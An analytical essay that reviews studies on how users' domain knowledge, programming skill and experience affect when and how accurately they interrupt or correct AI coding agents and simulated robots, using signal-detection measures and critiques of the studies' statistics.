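If Anthropic had published interruption rates by expertise, and they showed that experts interrupt more, the result would be partly true by construction. The model that rates expertise treats correcting the agent as a sign of it, and interrupting is one way to correct the agent. Suppose two equally knowledgeable accountants notice that the agent has matched payments by amount alone. If one objects and the other silently fixes the spreadsheet later, the first will probably get the higher rating. A third accountant, whose agent makes no mistakes, has nothing to correct and may also get a lower rating than she deserves.

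The link between expertise and success has a similar weakness because a model judges both after reading the full transcript, including its ending. A user's directions may look vaguer once the agent has misunderstood them. Tests and commits make verified success less dependent on the model's impressions, but the outcome can still influence its rating of expertise.

Corrections also help determine which sessions count as troubled, because Anthropic's failure score includes pushback and signs of dissatisfaction. An expert who objects to a faulty formula may put the session in the troubled group, and if the agent then fixes the formula, the session counts as a recovery. A novice who never notices the same fault may thank the agent and leave, and the session then counts as a success without trouble. The recovery rates therefore omit defects that users missed and that left no other sign in the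 transcript. If novices miss more of these defects, the true gap in success is wider than the published one.

Anthropic also notes in a footnote that the estimated value of the average troubled session roughly doubles from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top, so novices may be getting stuck on routine problems and experts on hard ones. Sessions on hard problems should be more difficult to rescue, which would make the experts' recovery rate more impressive. But experts may also abandon fewer sessions because their work is more valuable, which gives them more reason to persist. Anthropic reduces both effects by comparing sessions within bands of task value, though it bases its value estimates on freelance prices and describes them as coarse.

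A model can also misjudge expertise from the way people write. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 13 users of a business platform answered timed certification questions with help from an AI assistant. A model rated their queries from 0 (novice) to 2 (expert). It had scored experts higher than intermediate users on an earlier set of ordinary queries, but in the exam novices averaged 0.67 and experts 0.44. The novices had often stayed close to the wording of the exam questions, which made their queries longer and added jargon.

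Anthropic's model uses whole sessions, and a novice can't copy a series of accurate corrections from an exam paper. But a novice who pastes in a colleague's specification could still appear to give precise directions.

### The "expert nitpicker" label

The "expert nitpicker" label in SWE-chat is easy to misread for the same reason. Baumann and colleagues had a model assign each session one of four personas. Expert nitpickers keep a stable goal and make precise corrections, vague requesters leave most decisions to the agent, mind changers alter the goal partway through, and the fourth persona covers everyone else. Expert nitpicker was the most common persona, and it accounted for 36.7% even among sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code.

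The labelling instructions mention "deep domain knowledge", but the model has to infer it from the user's behaviour. The instructions also tell the model to choose "vague requester" for users who mostly send short commands or confirmations. A senior engineer who reads each plan, finds it sound and types "go ahead" could get that label. A novice who argues in technical detail for an unsuitable database could be labelled an expert nitpicker.

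The labels are also fairly noisy. Two human annotators agreed on 71 of 90 sessions, and the model matched the final human labels in 69 of 100. On average, 74.5% of a user's sessions were labelled with that user's most common persona. The changes between sessions may reflect different tasks or labelling errors, but either would make the persona a poor measure of what someone knows. A finding that expert nitpickers push back more would also largely restate how that persona is defined.

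### Measuring knowledge before the task

Researchers can avoid the circularity by measuring knowledge first and then giving everyone the same task and agent. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, did this with 20 professionals at a large technology company: five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. They used a survey in which participants rated their own data-science skills to divide them into eight experts and twelve novices. Four of the five software engineers were classed as novices, so the study separates domain expertise from programming skill unusually well. But the survey score also includes some tool experience, because it counts how often people used AI for data-science work.

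All participants had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left, so participants needed a reasonable substitute for that information. Without intervention, the agent built the substitute from the same variables it then used to make predictions, so the model's apparent accuracy of about 90% or more was meaningless.

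Fifteen participants got as far as building a model. Seven of the nine novices (78%) and four of the six experts (67%) had the flaw in their work, and none of these eleven noticed it. Only two participants recognised the danger, both expert data scientists. If expertise made no difference, there would still be a one in seven chance that both were experts. The result is therefore weak evidence that experts catch more flaws, and stronger evidence that people with domain expertise often miss a silent one.

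Experts and novices differed more clearly in how they worked. All four participants who gave the agent critical guidance when reviewing its work were experts, as were five of the six who steered its method by hand. Six of the nine people who pasted the task instructions straight into the agent were novices. One designer sent only two prompts, the first containing the full instructions and the second asking whether the result met the requirements. The finished notebook looked complete, and a reader of the transcript could easily have taken the session for a success, but the notebook contained the flaw and the designer could not explain how the model worked.

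On this shared task, novices tended to hand over larger pieces of work, while experts broke the task down. In Claude Code, by contrast, experts' prompts set off more actions, so the tasks people choose may explain much of the gap Anthropic found between experts and novices. Two of the eight experts produced a fully working analysis with example outputs, compared with six of the twelve novices, but the task's 30-minute limit penalises careful supervision more than ordinary work does.

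Knowledge helped people little if they didn't examine the work. Three experts scored zero on questions about what they had built. One of them had given the task to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Ma and colleagues did not report how often participants interrupted the agent. They present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

### Evidence from outside programming

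The agent in that experiment still wrote code. No published experiment outside programming appears to have recorded both the timing and the accuracy of interruptions by subject experts and non-experts supervising the same agent. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) records when participants intervene, but they differ in their expertise as robot operators.

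*Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) studies how AI affects accountants' efficiency and the quality of financial reports. It draws on a survey of 277 accountants and records from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI-based accounting software, which attaches confidence scores to its recommendations. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, senior accountants stepped in when the confidence score dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept even outputs that the software had flagged as uncertain. MIT Sloan reports only that experienced accountants may be better at interpreting the scores.

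According to CFO Dive, the researchers also suggested that less experienced accountants may underuse the software's suggestions. If junior staff accept more bad suggestions and reject more good ones, they have lower sensitivity. But stepping in when the software's confidence score is low isn't necessarily correct, since the entry may still be right. Seniority brings authority and experience with clients as well as knowledge of accounting.

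In *EduPanel* (2026), teaching experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. They had a moderate ability to tell correct ratings from incorrect ones (d′ of about 1.1) and leaned toward letting ratings stand (c of about 0.7). They were reviewing finished work, so the figures describe pushback more closely than interruption. The study also had no non-experts for comparison, so it can't show how much of this ability came from knowing about teaching.

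## Programming skill and missed defects

Anthropic found that software workers reach verified success in Claude Code only slightly more often than other people. Programming skill could still matter for supervising an agent, because success rates don't show how many errors people missed. To test whether skilled programmers catch more errors, researchers have to know where the errors are. *Looks Fine to Me* describes an experiment in which researchers planted errors. They measured participants' programming skill and the share of silent defects they resolved. The experiment didn't measure when people interrupt an agent, because participants judged edits that the agent had already finished.

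### An experiment with planted defects

The 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Six rated themselves beginners, able to read and write simple scripts, 23 intermediate and 7 advanced. In each task they asked the agent to write one function, and the agent put its code straight into the file. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, ask the agent questions and run a set of automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. The code had to pass these checks before they could submit it, but the instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality.

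The agent's first version was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two it was visibly broken, with failed checks and a comment that pointed to the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect that passed the checks. The researchers varied which tasks had which kind of code. Participants did the tasks in two rounds of three, with one of each kind per round. After the first round, they saw how their solutions had fared.

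In the billing task, the function had to calculate each member's total from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The silent defect made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. If a member paid $40 and later got it all back, the function returned a total of $40 instead of zero. Rerunning the example from the task description would not necessarily expose the error, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, because the function handled cancellations correctly. To find the error, participants had to test a refund or read the code that handled refunds. In the visibly broken version of this task, the function returned an empty result.

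Nine of the 12 people who faced the silent billing defect resolved it, the best result for any task, perhaps because most people know what a refund should do. Only one of 12 resolved the defect in a scheduling task. The function was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00, because the code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

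### Results by skill

More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects.

| Self-rated Python skill | People | Silent defects resolved | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% | 2 of 12 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% | 18 of 46 |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% | 8 of 14 |

Across all 36 people, the rank correlation between skill and resolution was .34 (p = .041), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The direction is plausible, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. If one more beginner task and one fewer advanced task had ended in success, the gap would have shrunk from 40 percentage points to 25, with rates of 25% and 50%.

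The tasks also varied widely in difficulty, and each person faced only two silent defects. The six beginners could easily have been given harder tasks than the seven advanced programmers by chance, and the reported correlation with skill does not appear to adjust for this.

The study also counted as failures four tasks in which participants recognised the defect but didn't fix it. The paper doesn't give these participants' skill levels. At the extreme, if all four were beginners' tasks, beginners would have recognised 6 of their 12 defects, nearly as large a share as the advanced programmers resolved. A user who can tell a real agent what is wrong can often leave the repair to it, so the results may overstate how much programming skill matters for detection.

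People who often handed multistep tasks to AI were not detectably more thorough or more successful at resolving defects than people who seldom did. With a sample of 36, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about .45 or larger, so it may have missed a modest effect. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people learn to spot an agent's errors just by using agents often.

### How people missed the defects

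Participants rarely accepted the code without checking it. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome, they went beyond the mandatory checks. In 23 tasks they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. They misread that evidence five times.

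People got better at this in the second round.

| Silent-defect tasks in which participants... | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| did more than run the mandatory checks | 33 | 32 |
| examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| resolved the defect by any route | 10 | 18 |

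The share of defects that participants resolved rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, though they checked their code about as often as before. After adjustment for the task, the gains in recognising and resolving defects remained statistically significant, but the gains at earlier stages did not. Between the rounds, participants had learned how well their first three solutions had performed. One said that failing a task they thought they had done well "made me think there might be a trap". The gain of 24 percentage points after a single round of feedback and practice was more than half the gap between beginners and advanced programmers.

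A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visibly broken task, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and over the whole session participants did about as well after encountering a visible failure as before (40% against 39%). If the effect is real, how well someone supervises an agent depends on what the agent did a few minutes earlier as well as on what the person knows.

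People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect unresolved. Confidence averaged 4.08 on the scheduling task, which almost everyone got wrong, and 4.50 on the billing task. Less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so a beginner who has missed an error is unlikely to ask a colleague to check the code.

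The time participants spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so looking for longer might not have been enough to resolve the others.

### Missing false alarms

*Looks Fine to Me* includes 72 tasks in which the agent's code was correct, but it doesn't report how often people needlessly changed that code. Without this false-alarm rate, it's unclear whether advanced programmers were better than beginners at telling defective code from correct code, more willing to object, or both. For example, if beginners had needlessly changed 5% of correct solutions and advanced programmers 31%, both groups would have been equally good at telling the two apart (a d′ of about 0.7), and the advanced programmers would have found more defects only because they suspected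 more of the code.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers a series of functions, each with an AI-written assertion (a line of code that checks the function's result), and asked whether the assertion was correct. Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones. If rejecting an incorrect assertion counts as a hit, the hit rate was 49% and the false-alarm rate was 26%. As a group, the programmers were therefore poor at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones (d′ of about 0.6) and leaned toward accepting them (c of about 0.3).

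One function returned a sorted list of the values that two lists share, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion failed when a value appeared twice in the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returned a single 1, but the assertion required two. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

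As in *Looks Fine to Me*, people were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. They took longer when they caught an incorrect assertion (123 seconds) than when they missed one (97 seconds). No one had to repair anything here, so they probably spent the extra time judging the assertion. Natural-language explanations of the assertions didn't help overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people were more confident than with no explanation and less accurate than with a complete one. A user who relies on an agent's summary of its work could be misled in the same way if the summary is incomplete.

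Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise or use of language models predicted accuracy, which seems to conflict with the results by skill in *Looks Fine to Me*. Both results could hold if skilled programmers rejected more assertions, both correct and incorrect, because they could then catch more errors without being more accurate overall. Kaufman and Murali's sample and task could also explain the difference. Most of their 86 programmers had at least moderate Python skills, so the study had few beginners to compare, and participants judged single lines of logic in an online survey instead of working with an agent on a whole function.

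### What students check and overlook

Studies of students show in more detail how people with limited programming skill check AI-written code. In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) watched 19 students, nine from an introductory course and ten from an advanced software engineering course, each spend an hour building a budgeting app with Replit. Replit's agent builds software from written requests, and the platform doesn't show the code by default.

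Introductory and advanced students both tested constantly, but almost always with ordinary inputs. Of 1,164 interactions with the working app, only 26 involved an edge case, such as a negative amount or an empty field, and no student wrote an automated test. This kind of testing would miss the many silent defects that appear only with unusual inputs. Four of the nine introductory students tried at least one edge case, compared with six of the ten advanced students. The difference is small. Inexperience may not be the main reason for either figure, since the apps often broke before students could try anything unusual. The groups differed more in reading code. Nine of the ten advanced students spent significant time interpreting code or logs, compared with four of the nine introductory students.

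The same study is one of the few to count students' interruptions. Its 19 students paused the AI a total of 12 times while it was generating a response, or two to three times per 100 prompts. Geng and colleagues don't break the pauses down by course or say whether they were warranted, so we can't tell from the count whether less experienced students interrupt too often or too rarely.

When a failure is visible, many beginners can deal with it. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in an introductory C course who wrote prompts for an AI assistant. When the assistant produced a correct program, the researchers replaced it with one containing a small bug, such as a sorting loop that started at the wrong position. Students saw which test had failed. They edited the code directly more often after these planted bugs than after failures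 caused by their own prompts, and their next attempt succeeded more often. However, these students knew from the failed test that something was wrong, while the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* who faced silent defects had to work that out for themselves.

Students also differ in how readily they accept code. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, gave 55 students a code-completion tool that sometimes suggested a wrong line, such as one that decreased a counter instead of increasing it. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the Tab key also accepted more of the planted errors (ρ = .73). This correlation is partly built in, because a student who accepted half of all suggestions at random would accept about half of the bad ones. The result shows that some students accepted suggestions much more readily than others, but not that they were worse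 at telling good suggestions from bad. Accepting the planted errors was only weakly related to how many tests a student's finished program passed (ρ = −.17).

Many objections to an AI's work don't require programming skill. *Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students recorded 962 exchanges with AI tools. The students reported 172 interventions, all after they had seen the output. In 74% of these, the output didn't suit the task, for example because it was too generic or went beyond the project's scope. Only 17% concerned an error of fact, logic or format. The course emphasised design over coding, which probably encouraged students to object to unsuitable output. Students rated 82% of the outputs as perfect, but no one checked those outputs for errors the students had missed.

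Together, these studies show fairly clearly that students tend to check whether the program runs and does roughly what they asked. They are much weaker evidence that students overlook more than professionals do, because none of them tested professionals on the same tasks.

### Why experienced developers accept more agent edits

In everyday use, experienced developers reject less of an agent's work, though they might be expected to reject more if they notice more defects. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of users of the coding tool Cursor. In Cursor's own account of the research, *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Schulz reports that developers accepted the agent's edits about 6% more often for each standard deviation of work experience. This increase is relative, so a 50% acceptance rate would become 53%. *What skills become most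 valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, from Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, reports that a standard deviation was 6.6 years and that the pattern held after controls for role, sector and seniority.

These data measure years of work and whether developers accepted the agent's edits, but not when they interrupted the agent or whether their decisions were correct. Years of work are also only a rough measure of programming skill. Schulz notes that acceptance depends on how well an edit matches what the user wanted and how much the user demands before applying it. Experienced developers could therefore accept more edits because they give better instructions and get better code, or because they review the code less strictly.

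Some direct evidence suggests that experienced developers give better instructions. They were more likely to have the agent plan before it wrote code, and people who planned first accepted more edits. Sarkar, quoted by LeadDev in *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), suggests that agents may shift programming toward "the semantic activity of instructing and evaluating agents". But planning messages alone can't explain the result, because each standard deviation of experience raised the chance of planning first by only 1.6 percentage points. Even if planners accepted twice as many edits as other people, this increase in planning would raise the overall acceptance rate by less than 2%.

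Planning may be one sign of a broader skill, though. Geng and colleagues observed that 29% of introductory students' prompts gave the AI almost no useful detail, such as "it's still not working", compared with 8% of advanced students' prompts. Seven of the ten advanced students pointed the AI to specific code or logs, while only one introductory student did. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, also found that experienced developers planned carefully and gave agents only a few tasks at a time.

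However, the same developers did not always read the code, which fits with laxer review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It followed 400 people as they reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The reviewers also wrote fewer comments, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. The approval rate for changes written by humans in the same projects did not rise over the period.

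Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, reviewers would have had fewer reasons to object or comment. Their study also tracks experience in reviewing agents' code, which a developer with 20 years of programming experience may lack.

Two other results from Sarkar's research complicate the idea that experience makes people less careful. Senior developers accept fewer suggestions than junior ones from Cursor's Tab feature, which completes code as the user types. If senior developers had lower standards in general, they should have accepted more Tab suggestions as well as more agent edits, although they might still read short suggestions closely and skim long agent edits. Designers accept agent edits 14% more often than engineers do. Most designers presumably have less programming skill,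 so high acceptance can't by itself be a sign of expertise.

Confidence may also play a part. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed people who program for research. Those with less than about four years of programming experience trusted the AI more than themselves, while those with more experience trusted themselves more. Their methods of checking the code varied little with experience. Experienced developers may accept an edit because they believe they would have noticed a fault, but the experiments on planted errors suggest this belief is often wrong.

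*Looks Fine to Me* offers the most useful comparison because every participant faced the same planted defects, which good instructions could not prevent. Advanced programmers let fewer of them through than beginners did. This favours better instructions over laxer review as the explanation for Sarkar's result, but only modestly, because the groups were small and participants knew that researchers were recording their screens and eye movements. Both explanations could also be true. A developer whose clear requests lead to fewer faulty edits can read each edit less closely and still let through no more errors than a careful beginner.

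## Whether novices step in too soon

The experiments on programming skill measured whether people caught errors in finished code, but not how soon they acted. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) measured when people with different amounts of robotics experience stepped in while supervising a simulated robot. Novices stepped in earlier than the others, and the robot did not clearly do better with their help than without it. The study measured the accuracy of interventions only indirectly, by how much ground the robot covered afterwards.

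### The tunnel experiment

The 27 participants were staff and PhD students at Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They watched a tracked robot explore four unknown tunnels. The aim was to cover as much ground as possible within a time limit. The screen showed the robot's camera feeds, its planned path and a 3D map that grew as it moved. A participant who thought the robot was in trouble could place one waypoint per tunnel, a spot on the map for the robot to head towards. The simulation stopped as soon as they placed it.

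Jiang and colleagues recorded the robot's runs in advance, so everyone saw the same events until they stepped in. Each run included a designed failure, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage or at a dead end. The researchers timed each intervention from 10 seconds after the robot got stuck, so earlier interventions had negative times. Because the recording continued past the intervention, they also knew what the robot would have done without help, which can't be learned from the record of an ordinary agent session.

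After the sessions, the researchers used a survey to sort participants into three groups by experience. The 11 novices had little or no experience of AI, robotics or similar simulations. The 11 intermediate participants knew something about AI and robotics but had never used this simulator. The five experienced participants had substantial experience with the simulator or in AI and robotics. "Expertise" here therefore combines experience with the simulator and knowledge of AI and robotics.

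Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups, who acted closer to the designed failure. If the analysis used seconds, the published figures imply that novices acted at most about 70 seconds earlier on average than everyone else. The standard deviation among people of the same level in the same tunnel was about 110 seconds, so many novices must have waited longer than many experienced participants.

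The researchers then ran the simulation forward from each waypoint to see how much ground the robot covered. It covered more after help from experienced and intermediate participants than after help from novices or no help. Novices' interventions made no significant difference compared with no help, and some made the robot do worse.

The reason may be where participants steered the robot rather than when they stepped in. Experienced participants directed it away from the trouble, while novices and intermediates often pointed it in an unhelpful direction. In the first tunnel, they sent it into the narrow passage where it was likely to get stuck. Participants could also intervene only once, so a novice who stepped in when the robot briefly hesitated could not do so again when it later failed. By contrast, someone who stops a coding agent too soon can let it continue and stop it again.

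Novices were nevertheless about as confident in their interventions as experienced participants. On a scale from 1 to 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediates 4.2, though only 19 of the 27 people answered. Intermediates had helped the robot more than novices had, so confidence was a poor guide to performance here too.

### The reasons people gave

Novices mostly mentioned things anyone could see on the screen, such as the robot stopping, being close to a wall, or retracing its route. Experienced participants more often described giving the robot time and then stepping in because its route was inefficient.

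A novice felt they should have acted sooner in the first tunnel, and in the second they stepped in "as soon as I saw continued difficulty". An experienced participant thought that with more patience they would have seen the robot return to the most efficient task by itself. Jiang and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the robot leads people to give it more time to recover. The comments support this, but participants gave them after each run and may not have known exactly what prompted them to act.

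In the third tunnel, by contrast, the robot made steady progress until late in the mission, when it reached an intersection and took a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter, unexplored one. Because it kept moving, nothing looked broken, and only a few participants recognised and corrected the mistake. Yet the degrees of freedom in the timing analysis imply that all 27 people intervened in this tunnel, so most must have been responding to something else. One intermediate participant waited until the robot had spent 10 to 20 seconds against a wall, because "it sometimes figures out an issue after that amount of time". The robot covered more ground in this tunnel by itself than with human help.

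### How firm the result is

The experienced group had only five members, so one or two unusual people could have shifted its average a lot. The comparison between novices and intermediates is more reliable because each of those groups had 11 members.

A larger problem is that the analysis appears to treat 108 runs by 27 people as if each run came from a different person. The published test of expertise is F(2, 96) = 5.35, with p = .006. The 96 is the 108 runs minus the 12 combinations of tunnel and expertise. But expertise varies between people, not between runs, so the test should have 24 degrees of freedom (27 people minus three groups).

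How much this matters depends on how consistent each person's times are across tunnels. If r is the correlation between those times, the corrected F is roughly 5.35 / (1 + 3r).

| Correlation between a person's times | Corrected F(2, 24) | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.35 | .01 |
| 0.2 | 3.34 | .05 |
| 0.5 | 2.14 | .14 |

The difference is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level if responses from the same person have a correlation of about 0.2 or more. People who habitually wait, say, 10 to 20 seconds would probably be at least that consistent. The finding that novices act earlier is therefore suggestive, and a study with more people could easily fail to replicate it.

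The comparison with the robot alone is weaker still. Its degrees of freedom imply only one unaided run per tunnel, so the lack of a significant difference (p = .13) is poor evidence that novices' help had no benefit. The follow-up comparisons that favour the more experienced groups have p-values below .001, which is hard to reconcile with an overall p of .036 for the same data.

Even if novices do act earlier, the experiment can't show that they act wrongly more often. Every run contained a failure, so there were no failure-free runs in which to count false alarms, and everyone intervened in every run, so there were no misses. Without false alarms and misses to count, nobody can calculate sensitivity (d′) or criterion (c). Novices may simply have had a lower criterion, meaning they needed less evidence of a failure before intervening.

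An older study, *An Adjustable Autonomy Paradigm For Adapting To Expert-Novice Differences* (Lewis, Tastan and Sukthankar, 2013), offers similar evidence. Its participants steered several robots by remote control to carry objects without dropping them. According to Jiang and colleagues, novices issued stop commands more often, while experts controlled the robots more decisively. But because participants were driving the robots themselves, a novice who stopped one after steering it badly was correcting their own mistake. The result is therefore only loosely related to interrupting an autonomous system.

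### When waiting is the better choice

Early intervention is a mistake only if the system would have recovered or if acting later would have worked better. Waiting can help when people control robot swarms, which are groups of robots that coordinate by following local rules. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, used "neglect benevolence" for the benefit of letting a swarm settle before giving it a new command. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people could learn to approximate the best moment to act, and that a display showing how far the swarm had settled could help them. Their participants were redirecting a swarm to a new goal, not correcting an error, but the finding makes it plausible that experienced robot operators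 had learned when to wait.

Software agents also recover from many of their errors, but from some types more often than others. *LH-Bench* (2026) examined 590 errors that coding agents made while turning visual designs into working websites. The agents corrected 70% of them without help. They recovered from more than 85% of errors that produced a structured message, such as a compiler's report of a syntax error, but from only 17% of those with ambiguous signs of a configuration problem. A user who interrupts at every clear error message would therefore often stop an agent that was likely to fix the error itself.

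An agent's earlier behaviour in the same task can also help a user decide whether to step in. Duan and colleagues found that agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, but from 47.5% of later errors of other types. Part of this gap may be because some types of error are easier to fix in general. Still, a user who has just seen an agent recover from choosing the wrong input field has some reason to wait if it makes the same mistake again.

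Waiting seems to achieve little if the agent then fixes only some of its errors. In the same study, agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18% when they recovered from some, and 21% when they recovered from none.

A series of errors can also be a warning. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, identified errors in 163 coding-agent sessions. In an exploratory analysis with provisional labels, they found that earlier errors in a session helped predict later ones. In one session, an agent tried to read a script from the wrong location although its search had already found the right one. Later, it read a file that contained a piece of setup, then reported that the setup was missing. Either error alone might not justify an interruption, but together they suggest that the agent was losing track of what it had seen.

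### Relying on visible trouble

Novices could both interrupt too soon and miss real errors if they judge an agent mainly by visible signs of trouble, such as a stall, a repeated action or an error message. These signs are easy to notice without knowing much about the agent or the task. But agents often overcome such trouble, so people who react to it will stop some agents that would have recovered. They will also overlook an agent that works smoothly towards the wrong result. In signal detection terms, they have low sensitivity because these signs are only weakly related to whether the agent needs help.

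Visible errors can be a poor guide to whether a coding agent will fail. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs by command-line agents using seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Visible error signals appeared in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones. A user who stopped every agent that showed such a signal would have had a d′ slightly below 0, no better than guessing. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error.

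Whether the agents responded to a signal was much more informative. Where signals appeared, agents responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs, but did so before recovery became impossible in only 37% of failed runs. If a user could recognise the agents that were ignoring their errors and stop only those, H would be 63% and F would be 8%, for a d′ of about 1.7. This estimate is optimistic because the annotators had seen how each run ended. Still, it suggests that experienced users might learn to look for whether an agent responds to its errors.

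Many serious errors had no early visible sign. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7, but the median first visible sign came at about step 16. One agent failed to move into the project's folder at step 2 and assumed it had succeeded because no error message appeared. It then built an entire website in the wrong place, and a user would have seen no error until step 23, when the agent tried to save the work to the project's version history.

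Knowing what the task requires can help reveal such errors. Zhao and colleagues showed a language model the opening parts of 600 of the runs, half of which had failed, and asked whether the agent had already passed the point after which it never recovered. The model caught 18% of such cases when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given its requirements. For errors where the agent had neglected a stated requirement, the share rose from 3% to 22%, but for obstacles in the computing environment it rose only from 38% to 42%. The test used a model rather than people, but the pattern is what one would expect if knowledge mainly helps people find errors that the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal.

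If this explanation is right, novices should act sooner than experts when an agent stalls, and the two groups should differ more in catching silent errors than visible ones. Hiding error messages or adding harmless pauses should also change novices' timing more than experts'.

In the robot experiment, the timing of interventions and the reasons novices gave both fit the first prediction. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners resolved silent defects at a lower rate, which fits part of the second prediction, but the study's results by skill don't show whether the gap was smaller for visible defects. No study has tested the effect of hiding or adding signs of trouble.

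One result fits this explanation less well. People who depend on visible signs should particularly want the robot to ask for help explicitly. Most participants did prefer that, and the preference looked stronger among novices, but expertise had no statistically significant effect on it. Jiang and colleagues also don't say whether the few people who noticed the silent error in the third tunnel were experienced. If they were mostly novices, that would count against the explanation.

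We can only infer from the robot experiment that the explanation applies to software agents, because no study has timed novices and experts interrupting the same software agent. The robot operators had nothing to do but watch, and could see on a map when the robot stopped moving. People using a coding agent are often doing other work, and a pause in the agent's output is harder to interpret.

### New users who seldom interrupt

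Anthropic found that new Claude Code users interrupt only about 5% of turns. That figure doesn't measure how long they wait once trouble appears, so it can't show whether they step in too soon. The robot experiment had the opposite limitation, since everyone intervened once per run and only the timing could vary.

A low overall rate is also possible when new users are both hasty and unobservant, as in this invented example of 100 turns.

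| Type of turn | Turns | New user interrupts | Experienced user interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trouble that the agent will overcome | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Deviation without visible trouble | 15 | 1 | 7 |
| No trouble | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| All turns | 100 | 5 | 9 |

The new user makes twice as many unnecessary interruptions as the experienced user and misses 14 of the 15 deviations, while the experienced user misses 8. The new user still interrupts less often overall because most of the errors worth stopping give no visible sign. Approval prompts could lower new users' interruption rate further by letting them object without interrupting.

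The explanation is compatible with both a high and a low rate, so the 5% figure doesn't support it either. Anthropic could test it by comparing why users with different levels of experience interrupt. If new users rely on visible signs of trouble, a larger share of their interruptions than of experienced users' should come when the agent is slow or hanging, or just after an error message. If the shares are the same on similar tasks, the explanation is probably wrong for coding agents, though it could still hold for robots.

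## Familiarity with the codebase

An excellent engineer who is new to a codebase can understand every line an agent writes and still miss that the change is wrong for the project. There is little evidence on how much this affects interruptions. Researchers have described how people supervise agents in familiar and unfamiliar work, and have compared review comments and working time, but they haven't measured whether people who know a codebase interrupt earlier or more accurately.

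### What a maintainer can see

A maintainer, someone who looks after a project over a long period, knows its unwritten conventions. Suppose every part of a program returns a task's ID as a number, and an agent adds a part that returns it as text. A maintainer would recognise the mismatch without running the code. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), a controlled study of what coding agents follow when they extend existing code, includes a choice of this kind. Its hidden tests pass with either form, so they can't show which one fits the project.

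Maintainers also know the reasons for odd designs. For example, a shop's checkout might wait two seconds before retrying a payment because faster retries once charged customers twice. If an agent asked to speed up the checkout removes the wait, a newcomer may think the change is a sensible improvement. Maintainers also know which files should not change. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns when its user wants to be consulted. One of the paper's sample rules forbids the agent to write to the folder that holds the live service's settings.

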